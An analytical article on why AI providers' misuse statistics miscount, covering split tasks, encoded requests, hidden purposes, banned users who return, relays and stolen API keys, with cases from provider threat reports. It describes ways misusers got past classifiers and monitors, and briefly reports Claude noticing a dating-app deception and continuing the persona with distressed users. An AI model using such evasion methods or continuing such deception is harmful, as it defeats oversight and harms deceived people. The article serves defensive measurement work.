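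Sun and colleagues prove that a provider's logs can be identical whether or not one actor is pooling the answers from several accounts. The requests, their order, the accounts and the provider's decisions are all the same. The proof applies to tasks spread over accounts that the provider cannot link, where no single account receives enough to complete the task.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and has correctly confirmed misuse on 200 of them. Another 300 accounts each requested one of three pieces of software, with 100 accounts requesting each piece. Each piece is harmless alone, but together they make a tool for fraud. In one scenario, 100 fraudsters each hold three of these accounts and combine the pieces. In the other, the 300 accounts belong to unrelated customers who each need one piece for their own work. Nobody else misuses the service in either scenario.

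| | Fraudsters pool the answers | Nobody pools the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed misuse accounts | 200 | 200 |
| Observed rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Actual misuse accounts | 500 | 200 |
| True rate | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity of the whole process | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The provider has either missed 60% of the misuse accounts or found them all, and its logs are compatible with both. It can't correct for any misses because it would need to know which case is true to choose the sensitivity. The number of actors is just as uncertain. If a single fraudster held all 300 accounts, the true rate by account would still be 0.5%, but one misuser would be behind them instead of 100.

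Running another classifier over the logs does not solve this problem. Sun and colleagues show that the result also covers scores, summaries and other signals that the provider computes from the same records, because identical records produce the same signals in both worlds. More months of the same kind of data would give the provider a more precise count of the requests for each piece, but no new information about who combined them.

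The provider can give a range. In the example, the true rate by account lies between 0.2% and 0.5%, depending on how many of the 300 accounts belong to fraudsters. To give a range this narrow, the provider must know that only those 300 accounts could hold part of a harmful task. On a real service, many requests for code or technical explanations could be part of a harmful task, and an upper limit that included them all would be too high to be useful.

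Logs still have some value despite this result. Accounts often leave traces that connect them, such as similar timing or network routes, and a provider may have good reason to think pooling is the likelier explanation. But that judgement rests on assumptions about how fraudsters and ordinary customers behave, which the provider cannot fully check from the logs.

Evidence from outside the logs can show whether separate accounts contributed to the same task. Sun and colleagues mention reliable identity checks and trusted records of what happens to an answer after it leaves the service. If investigators found a fraud tool containing code from three of the 300 accounts, that would settle the question for those three but not for the other 297.

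### GTG-1002 and ScopeCreep

The best-known real case of a split task is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

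The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task appeared legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the overall plan and combined the results from different sessions, so no instance of Claude needed the full context. The attackers also claimed to be doing defensive security testing.

According to Anthropic, the campaign came to light because "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". The company then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. Persistence is visible only across the whole campaign, not in any single request. If providers usually find split tasks this way, their counts are more likely to include large operations than small ones.

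Reviewers judging the requests one at a time could have found almost no misuse, because the individual tasks looked legitimate. Once investigators knew what the requests were for, they could have counted thousands of them as misuse. The campaign adds one to a count of actors and about 30 to a count of targets. Outsiders don't know how much it adds to a count of accounts, because Anthropic did not publish the number it banned.

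Anthropic first wrote in its public summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. At the mistaken speed, the AI would have made at least 3.6 million requests in an hour. A misuse rate calculated with that figure in the numerator would have been far too high.

In response to the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began work on ways to investigate large distributed operations. If similar activity appears more often in later counts, some of the increase may be due to these changes.

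OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who split the development of Windows malware across ChatGPT accounts. The actor hid the malware in a fake copy of a popular video game tool. The actor used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

OpenAI credits the discovery to its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how that process connected the accounts. The company banned all the accounts and worked with the site hosting the malicious software to have the software removed. OpenAI saw no evidence that the software had spread widely.

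Some of the actor's requests in this case were ordinary, such as one for help with a web request that wasn't working. A classifier might well have flagged another request, about changing antivirus settings, even without seeing the rest. A count of single requests could have included a few from this actor, but they would have looked like unrelated cases from people who had each used ChatGPT once. Counting accounts without linking them would have been just as misleading, because each account contained only one conversation.

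A count of banned accounts would include every account in the ScopeCreep cluster, but OpenAI does not say how many there were. GTG-1002 adds most to a count of requests, while an operation like ScopeCreep could add more to a count of accounts.

### How common splitting is

The providers detected both of these cases, and companies publish only some of the cases they find. A larger collection exists for cyber misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. It had found them through automated safeguards and investigations. GTG-1002 was active during that period, so several of the accounts could belong to that one group. Even a complete breakdown of this collection would describe only detected misuse. Split tasks are harder to detect, so they are probably rarer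 among detected cases than among all cases.

Experiments can't show how common splitting is either. Liao and colleagues say their tests show only that splitting can happen, and that estimating how often it happens in deployment would take sensitive production logs that they don't have. A provider has such logs, but it would still face the problem of the two worlds wherever it could not link the accounts.

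An estimate of the misuse rate therefore has to include a guess at the share of misusers who split their tasks. The first month of the earlier example had 1,320 confirmed misusers. If the process finds 90% of misusers who don't split their tasks and none of those who do, the true number is about 1,630 when 10% of misusers split their tasks, 2,095 when 30% do, and 2,933 when half do. The confirmed count is the same in all three cases, so a provider that publishes a single estimate should state which share it assumed.

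## Encoded content and concealed purposes

A misuser who does everything in one conversation, from one account, can still go uncounted. The classifier may be unable to process the content because the user has encoded it or written in a language that was rare in the classifier's training data. The content may be readable but reveal nothing about what the user wants it for. Or the classifier may process everything correctly and not flag it, because the provider built it to stop something else.

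The classifier misses content it can't decode, but a reviewer with a decoded copy could correct the error. If a user hides the purpose of a conversation, the classifier labels it wrongly, and a human reviewer who reads the same conversation will probably do the same. When content falls outside what the classifier is meant to stop, failing to flag it is not an error, and whether the count is too low depends on how the provider defines misuse.

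### When the model understands more than its monitor

A provider runs its classifiers on a huge number of conversations, so it has a strong reason to keep them cheap to run. The chatbot is usually a much larger model. If it has learned a code or language that the classifier hasn't, it can answer a request that the classifier cannot interpret.

A filter that uses little compute cannot always close this gap. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, for some language models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The Rogan-Gladen estimator could not correct for the misses, as with tasks split into harmless-looking parts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The result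 doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude is such a model, or how often misusers exploit the gap.

Developers can narrow the gap by giving the monitor access to the model's internal processing. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system first uses a probe, a very small classifier that works from the numbers the chatbot computes internally while it handles a conversation. The probe can therefore use any information the chatbot has extracted from the conversation. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier reads the request and reply together, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be recognisably harmful next to its request.

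*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the system, compares the scores that different monitors gave to the same attempts. The probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. This suggests that the probe catches some cases that a second ordinary classifier would miss.

Disguise also makes the model less useful to the misuser. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise to difficult science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers warn that misusers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

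### When a classifier reads the content and passes it anyway

Some encoded requests get past a classifier that can decode them. In *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two openly available safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, each in plain text and in 19 altered forms ranging from light edits to ciphers. They then trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests using a classifier's internal states on plain text, and applied it to the encoded versions. If the probe still worked, the classifier's internal states represented the harmful content, whatever verdict it gave.

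With one of the lighter encodings, Llama Guard 3 classified about 8 of the 100 harmful requests as safe even though the probe could detect the harm in its internal states. WildGuard did the same with about 7. This shows that the classifiers' internal states contained the information, but not that the classifiers could have used it to reach a verdict.

A missed misuse request lowers a classifier's sensitivity by the same amount whether its content was never represented inside the classifier or was represented but not flagged. The provider may be able to find requests of the second kind later. If it has kept the conversations, it could run a probe on the classifier's internal activations for them and correct its earlier count. To find the first kind, it would need a different model or a decoded copy of the content.

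Probes can also find misuse that isn't there, so without careful controls, a provider using them to correct an undercount could add false cases. In the researchers' first analysis, Llama Guard 3 seemed to have decoded and passed 77 of 100 harmful requests in one cipher. But the model it was built from couldn't decode that cipher, so the probe was probably responding to surface features of the text. After controlling for request length and several other problems, the researchers trusted the probe on only 3 encodings for Llama Guard 3, down from 17, and 4 for WildGuard, down from 12.

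Neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests in any genuine cipher. With another encoding, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none, so providers using different classifiers could get very different misuse counts from identical traffic. Both classifiers are small, and a large provider's own classifier may detect more of these requests. The tests were all in English, so they don't show how much misuse in less common languages goes uncounted.

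### When encoding itself raises a flag

A provider can also treat encoding itself as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers. This helps with content that a classifier can't read, but it also affects programmers, puzzle-setters and students of cryptography who have innocent reasons to send encoded text.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 2,000 contain encoded text and 40 of those 2,000 are misuse. A classifier that can't decode any of them will flag none of the 40 if it ignores encoding. If it flags everything encoded, it catches all 40 along with 1,960 harmless requests. Flagged encoded text then makes up 0.2% of all requests, fifty times the true rate of encoded misuse, 0.004%. Reviewers who could decode the text would bring the confirmed rate back to 0.004%, but they would have to open 50 requests for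 each real case.

Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that their two classifiers reacted to encoding itself. On the six combinations of classifier and encoding that passed all their checks, at most 1 in 100 harmful requests was blocked without the probe detecting its content. This result was easier to obtain because they used a generous setting of the probe.

One of their results shows that encoding could make the flag rate fall as misuse rises. WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests in one encoding, but 45 of the 100 harmless requests in plain text. If every misuser used that encoding and everyone else wrote in plain text, the flag rate would fall from 44.8% to 43.0% as misuse rose from 1% to 10% of requests. The harmless requests in the test were about the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, so WildGuard would flag far fewer harmless requests in ordinary traffic,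 and the flag rate might not fall there.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in live traffic. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives this as a share of all queries, while Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. If Anthropic's description is right, all of the roughly 500 flags per million harmless queries were false alarms. If the paper's description is right, some of the flags may have been real misuse. Neither publication gives the number of confirmed misuse cases, so the figure can't be turned into a misuse rate.

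The published misuse rate also depends on which stage of the system produces it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, 110 times the final flag rate. A count of suspected misuse based on those referrals would consist mostly of requests that the system later allowed.

### Ordinary requests with a hidden purpose

A request in plain language can also give no sign of its purpose. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. Most of the work involved supplier searches, tender documents and emails asking for quotations. In one case, the user sought German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China and claimed that the customer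 wanted them for civilian biomedical work.

Anthropic says the requests seem "individually mundane", which makes this kind of activity hard to identify. But the actor also had Claude write briefings in Russian that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A classifier trained to look for sanctions evasion might have flagged the briefings, though a reviewer who saw only the emails would have seen a buyer asking for a price.

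Even a reviewer who could see the whole account would have had difficulty deciding which requests to count as misuse. Part of the work was a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard. For some of the other orders, Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the final customer had any connection to the government or the defence industry. Two careful reviewers could agree that the account broke the rules and still count very different numbers of misuse requests.

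When reviewers can't see a session's purpose, they also get the classifier's sensitivity wrong. Suppose that 1,000 sessions involve misuse, 400 openly and 600 with a hidden purpose. The classifier flags 360 of the open sessions and none of the hidden ones. Reviewers confirm the 360 and then read every unflagged session on the service, which no provider could do in practice. They find the 40 open sessions that the classifier missed, but they label the 600 hidden ones as legitimate. They therefore calculate a sensitivity of 90% (360 of 400), when the true figure is 36% (360 of 1,000).

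The classifier caught 36% of the 1,000 misuse sessions, but the provider would conclude that there were only 400 and that the classifier had caught 90% of them. A second reviewer for each session wouldn't help much, because both reviewers would see the same harmless text and probably agree. The provider would need information from outside the conversation to correct the error.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups developing malicious software. ChatGPT refused their directly malicious requests, but it supplied pieces of code that OpenAI calls "not inherently malicious" unless somebody misuses them elsewhere. OpenAI connected the accounts to the groups after seeing them post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. A count of requests that looked malicious would include the refused ones, which gave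 the criminals nothing, and could leave out the ones that helped them.

### The dating apps

Another case of hidden purpose in Anthropic's report is a network of more than 20 dating apps. A China-based studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles in the feed were personas run by Claude. Users who used up their message quota had to pay to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

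The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any exchange. The same messages could have been legitimate on an app whose customers knew they were talking to an AI. The studio did instruct the personas never to reveal that they were automated, but an honest role-play app might use a similar rule to keep its characters in role.

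There were occasional signs of harm. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the problem in its written reasoning but continued in the persona anyway. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that read this reasoning might have produced enough flags to start an investigation, but the flagged messages would have been a tiny fraction of the 2.36 million.

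Suppose a service handled 500 million messages in those two weeks and had already confirmed 500,000 of them as misuse, a rate of 0.1%. If it then discovered the dating apps and counted all their messages as misuse, the rate would rise to 0.57%, while a count by actor would rise by one. A single judgement about one customer can therefore raise the rate by message almost sixfold. If nobody had looked into the apps, that rate would have been too low by the same factor.

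### Work that the classifier was meant to allow

In two of the biological cases in Anthropic's report, the classifier worked as intended, but the activity still worried the company. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom compounds and software for optimising them, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

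Anthropic writes that its biology classifier let most of this work through "by design". The classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects concerned new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were using Claude from unsupported regions. A breakdown of bans by reason would therefore count these bans under regional policy breaches and not under biological misuse.

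Anthropic also found a researcher planning experiments on how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, this researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic says this is because its classifiers reliably block such work on the stronger models.

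A misuse rate for the stronger models alone would not count this researcher. It could fall as more people in the same position moved to weaker models, even if the activity did not decline. A rate that covered every model would count the researcher only if the weaker models' classifiers had flagged the work or an investigator had found it.

Anthropic estimates that the two models gave mostly clerical help and contributed much less than a stronger model would have. This is the company's own judgement of how well its safeguards worked, although it fits the models' limited abilities. A count of messages doesn't reflect this difference, because it weights a weak model's help with data analysis the same as a strong model's expert advice.

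Anthropic argues that no classifier could settle such cases, because a user's intent can't be identified reliably in highly technical fields where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. One grant application in the report concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Its stated focus was weakening a virus, and the classifiers let it through, but Anthropic notes that the same findings could help someone preserve or enhance what makes the virus dangerous.

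Users may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If such a researcher used a chatbot today, everything they said about their purpose could be sincere and the work could still serve a weapons programme. A classifier that relies on stated intent will mainly catch people who carelessly disclose a harmful purpose.

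Stricter classifiers would also flag more honest scientists. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but don't say by how much. Anthropic would prefer to solve this by offering its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has checked, which would give it evidence about the person as well as the text.

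### How the definition changes the rate

There is a good argument against counting all such work as misuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the researchers intended harm, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* notes that the work may have overlapped with legitimate research into vaccines or treatments. If most of it was legitimate, counting all of it would make the measured misuse rate too high.

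In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson collects reactions from other scientists. Kristian Andersen called the work "just basic research". Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence, said it was impossible to tell whether the research was related to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researcher's publications, institution and funding. A classifier can't reliably get any of this from a conversation.

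Wain-Hobson disagrees with those who play the cases down, because the researchers hid their identities and got around safeguards, which he does not think conscientious scientists do. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence on its own. Anyone in an unsupported region has to conceal their location to use Claude, whether they are working on a weapon or a vaccine. The instruction to keep a toxin's identity vague is harder to explain by regional restrictions, though a scientist might give it to protect unpublished work.

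Anthropic's own search shows how much a measured misuse rate depends on the definition of misuse. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

Anthropic doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the following split is invented. Suppose each of the 35 efforts used one account on a service with 100,000 accounts, and the classifier flagged two of them, one seeking information about a known weapon and one doing dual-use work for a concealed military sponsor. Each row of the table adds another group to the definition of misuse.

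| Definition of misuse | Accounts that qualify | True rate | Qualifying accounts flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a known biological weapon | 1 | 0.001% | 1 | 100% |
| Also dual-use work for a concealed military sponsor | 5 | 0.005% | 2 | 40% |
| Also all other work with notable dual-use potential | 10 | 0.010% | 2 | 20% |
| Also ordinary science at the same institutions | 35 | 0.035% | 2 | 6% |

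The true rate rises 35-fold from the top row to the bottom, and the classifier goes from perfect to nearly useless, even though the users' behavior and the classifier's flags are the same in every row. The flag on the account with the military sponsor is a false alarm under the first definition and correct under the others.

The last definition is hard to defend because it counts people as misusers based on where they work. The first leaves out cases that most people would want a provider to investigate. The choice between the middle two depends partly on how much dual-use risk one is willing to call misuse, which can't be settled by collecting more data.

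A provider that changes its definition of misuse also has to remeasure its detection sensitivity. Suppose it measured a sensitivity of 100% under the first definition and then counted cases under the second. It would confirm two accounts, divide by 1 and conclude that there were two misusers, when there are five under the second definition.

Providers change what their classifiers cover. Anthropic has given Claude Fable 5 stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology requests, and it recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. These additions will probably make later counts higher than earlier ones even if misuse doesn't change. To compare the two periods fairly, Anthropic would have to run the new classifiers over the old conversations it still has, or report the added categories separately.

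## Banned users who return, shared accounts and stolen keys

When a provider bans accounts for misuse, it removes the misusers its classifiers detect, so the misusers left in the traffic it measures next are more often ones the classifiers miss. A banned user also learns that they were detected and may guess why. If they return, their new account usually has no earlier warnings and no history for a stateful monitor to use.

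### A thousand misusers who always come back

Suppose the same 1,000 people misuse a service month after month, each with one account at a time. Every month, the provider bans half of the misusers it has never banned before. Banned users open another account at the start of the next month and are more careful with it, so the provider bans only 10% of these returning users each month.

| Month | Never banned before | Back after a ban | Bans this month | Sensitivity |
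|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 300 | 30% |
| 3 | 250 | 750 | 200 | 20% |
| 4 | 125 | 875 | 150 | 15% |

Monthly bans fall by 70%, although 1,000 people misuse the service throughout. The provider could easily conclude that its bans are working. If every banned misuser had left for good, monthly bans would have been 500, 250, 125 and about 63. Both series fall quickly at first, and on a real service, where new misusers keep arriving, it would be hard to tell from the bans alone whether banned misusers were leaving for good.

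The four months add up to 1,150 bans, which is more than the number of misusers. Counting each ban as one actor therefore gives a total that is too low in every month but too high over the whole period. About 940 people lost at least one account, and the other 210 or so bans were repeats.

The length of the reporting period also affects the true rate by account. There are 1,000 misuse accounts in any month, but the same people use 2,000 accounts over the four months. If honest users keep their accounts, the true rate by account roughly doubles when the provider reports every four months instead of every month. A half-yearly total of bans, like the one Anthropic publishes, allows even more time for the same people to be banned repeatedly.

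The total number of bans can grow even faster when a provider gets better at recognising returning users. After banning the Moscow procurement manager described earlier, Anthropic added monitoring to detect attempts to open new accounts. If such monitoring catches someone at sign-up 20 times, the total rises by 20 because enforcement is working, even though that person has sent no further requests.

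### Returning actors in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI says that large scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, with some changes in behaviour. Its October 2025 report describes in detail the return of "Stop News", a covert influence operation from Russia that OpenAI first exposed in October 2024. The operation's activity was consistent with the work of a marketing company.

The first version of Stop News used unusually many AI-generated images. After its return, it mostly produced text, including scripts for short news videos. VIGINUM, a French government agency, also observed a sharp drop in the operation's use of AI images after OpenAI and Meta published reports about it. A provider that searched only for the old pattern of image requests would have found much less of the new activity. The content still appeared on websites posing as the same news outlets, which probably made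 the operation easier to recognise. If the operators had changed their websites too, the provider might have counted them as a new actor.

OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It is unclear whether that total counts Stop News once or twice, and the same is true of STORM-2035, an operation OpenAI listed as "recidivist" in June 2025. A few repeats would not change a total of 40 very much, but repeats could matter in a count of thousands of accounts that nobody has investigated individually.

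Even a close investigation may not settle whether an actor has returned. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. An X account that posted one of the cartoons had also shared images used by an operation OpenAI exposed in October 2025. OpenAI considered this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". A count could reasonably treat the two operations as one actor or two, so giving both numbers would be fairest.

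Operators in another campaign in that report planned backup accounts for social media, not for ChatGPT. If chatbot misusers did the same, a replacement account could already have an ordinary-looking history when the original was banned.

### When the misuse moves to another service

Some banned users move to another provider instead of returning. The first provider has not missed these cases, because its true misuse rate covers only its own service. That rate falls along with the observed one, even if the person does just as much harm elsewhere. Measuring AI misuse worldwide would require counts from several providers and a way to match actors across them.

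Companies can at least occasionally match the same actor across services. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z", and later linked the actor behind it to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. Adding the two companies' counts together would count this actor twice. The link doesn't show that the actor switched to Claude because of the ban, since it could have been using both services all along.

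A refusal can also push misuse out of a provider's view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort described in those reports involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on other platforms, and used AI models the operators ran themselves. OpenAI banned one ChatGPT account, which was the correct count for its own service but would be a poor guide to the size of the operation.

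### Account pools and the distillation campaigns

An actor with many accounts can continue after losing some of them. The largest published examples come from distillation, which is training one AI model on another's answers so that it imitates the other. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, typically through networks of fake accounts.

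Anthropic first disclosed such campaigns in February 2026 and has since attributed more to seven Chinese AI labs. It gives the total number of exchanges for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
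| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for roughly four-fifths of them, so a rate based on requests would mostly reflect what Alibaba did, while a count of actors would include it as one of seven labs.

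The number of accounts is a poor guide to the volume of misuse. Zhipu's ten-day campaign put 770,609 exchanges through one stage of its process, or about 2,800 for each of its 273 accounts. Xiaomi averaged about 270 exchanges per account over 20 days. Xiaomi would rank well ahead of Zhipu by banned accounts but behind it by exchanges.

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. The ban therefore added nearly 5,000 cases to a count of accounts without ending the misuse. The campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Even at that rate, 151 million exchanges would take about 50 days, so the operation must have been active for more than half of the 92 days from May to July. It is hard to say how much the ban slowed the operation, but moving so much traffic takes effort, and the total might have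 been higher without the ban.

Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different organisations often use the same proxy services. Adding up the accounts behind each lab's campaign could therefore count some of them two or three times. It may also be impossible to correctly assign a shared account to a single actor.

Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This should give a more accurate count of actors. It may also make monthly ban counts more uneven, because accounts could stay active while investigators connect them and then be banned together. A sudden rise in bans would then reflect the end of an investigation, possibly long after the misuse began.

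The campaigns are also evidence that misusers learn from what a provider blocks. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. If the failed attempts set off flags, the lab's flag rate would have been highest while it was extracting very little from Claude, and would have dropped once the larger campaign began.

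### Who sent the requests?

In Moonshot's case, customers rather than the misusers wrote many of the requests. These customers believed they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges as training material. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

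A classifier looking for harmful content would probably not have flagged most of these requests, since they were ordinary questions from Moonshot's customers. They count as misuse because of what Moonshot did with the answers. A count of misusers should therefore include one company, regardless of how many customers it had.

Anthropic believes that one of those customers, someone connected to the Chinese military, used what they took to be Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. If so, some of the requests were misuse by both the customer and Moonshot. The customer would belong in a count of people who misused Claude, though they had no Claude account and didn't know they were using Claude.

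A reseller run by Russian and Ukrainian speakers claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, while also stealing their Anthropic login details. Any customers with harmful plans would have thought they were misusing Claude, but their requests would not appear in Claude's traffic.

SenseTime obtained part of its training material by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. Those people had used Claude through intermediaries, which logged the conversations and sold them. The provider's logs of those conversations would contain only the original users' requests, so a classifier could label every request correctly and still miss what happened to the answers afterwards.

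All these attributions rest on Anthropic's own evidence. The company says it has high confidence in them, but outsiders can't inspect the account records, and the accused labs are its competitors. The number of exchanges is probably less open to dispute than the number of actors. If Alibaba's two pools had belonged to two unrelated operators, the total would still be 151 million exchanges, but the count of actors would rise by one.

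### One account with a dozen customers

Relays pass many customers' requests to an AI service through accounts they control. They also make many actors look like one, the opposite error from counting one actor several times. The orthopoxvirus grant application mentioned earlier came from a relay account. Anthropic found that the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer drafted the whole application in about an hour.

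Suppose a provider decides to count the application as misuse. As an invented example, say the account carries 30,000 messages from 13 customers, and 150 of the messages concern the application. If the provider treats the account as one misuser and counts all its messages, it records 30,000 misuse messages, 200 times the true number. If it counts only the 150, its message count is correct, but it may still believe that one person sent all 30,000.

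The count by account is one in either case. The count by actor depends on whether it includes the relay's operator, who broke the access rules but may have known nothing about the application. The other 12 customers might have had harmless purposes, or some might have been unnoticed misusers, and a provider that closes the case after banning the account won't find out which.

Shared accounts also weaken monitors that read a user's requests together, because these monitors treat an account's history as one person's. On a relay account, a monitor might mistake harmless questions from several customers for one person's harmful plan, or miss one customer's harmful plan among everyone else's messages.

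The relay's operator may also have been a returning actor. The account was created shortly before its first use, and the operator logged in through proxies also used by an account farm that Anthropic had banned. The shared proxies are good evidence of a connection, but unrelated customers can use the same proxies, so they don't prove that the same people ran the relay and the farm. A clearer case is another relay, used by researchers working on the chikungunya virus, whose operator regained access within days of a ban.

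Links between accounts can cause overcounting in another way. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If Anthropic banned all nine, its total of banned accounts rose by nine, though only one of them contained any weapons work.

### Misuse inside honest customers' accounts

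An API key is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use an AI model, and the provider uses it to identify which account to bill. A person who steals a key can send requests that appear to come from its owner. They don't need an account of their own, so the provider has no account of theirs to ban.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist had 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14. In another case, a criminal stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

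Suppose a misuser holds 20 stolen keys, each from a different customer. Every customer sends 100,000 legitimate requests in a month, and the misuser adds 1,000 to each account. The misuse totals 20,000 requests but makes up only about 1% of each account's traffic. If a monitor judged the accounts by their overall behaviour, all 20 would look like established businesses operating as usual.

The true count by account is now ambiguous, because twenty accounts contain misuse but none of them belongs to a misuser. The count by actor is one, and that actor isn't on the provider's list of customers. If the provider flags five of the accounts and its reviewers mistake the owners for misusers, it records five misusers, none of whom is the real one.

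If the provider then discovers the theft, cancels the keys and lets the owners keep their accounts, the count of banned accounts returns to zero, although the misuse was real. The same happens if the provider bans the owners and they appeal successfully. A ban can therefore be overturned even when the classifier flagged the requests correctly, because the reviewers were wrong about who sent them. Some of the bans that Anthropic overturned on appeal could be such cases, which would make the overturned share a less reliable measure of false alarms.

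An account's owner knows better than the provider what the account is supposed to be used for, and an unexpected bill may be the owner's first sign that a key was stolen. If many thefts are discovered this way, heavy misuse will be easier to find than light misuse, and the known cases will make the typical theft look larger than it is.

### The trade in stolen keys

Stolen keys are also for sale. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes research by the security company Bitsight, which followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One seller advertised an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The buyer supplies the keys and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the scans.

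The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers. Bitsight couldn't verify this, and the seller has a reason to exaggerate. Even an accurate figure would be of little use for estimating a misuse rate. A finding is a possible weakness in a computer, and the number of findings doesn't show how many requests the tool made, how many keys it used or how many people bought it.

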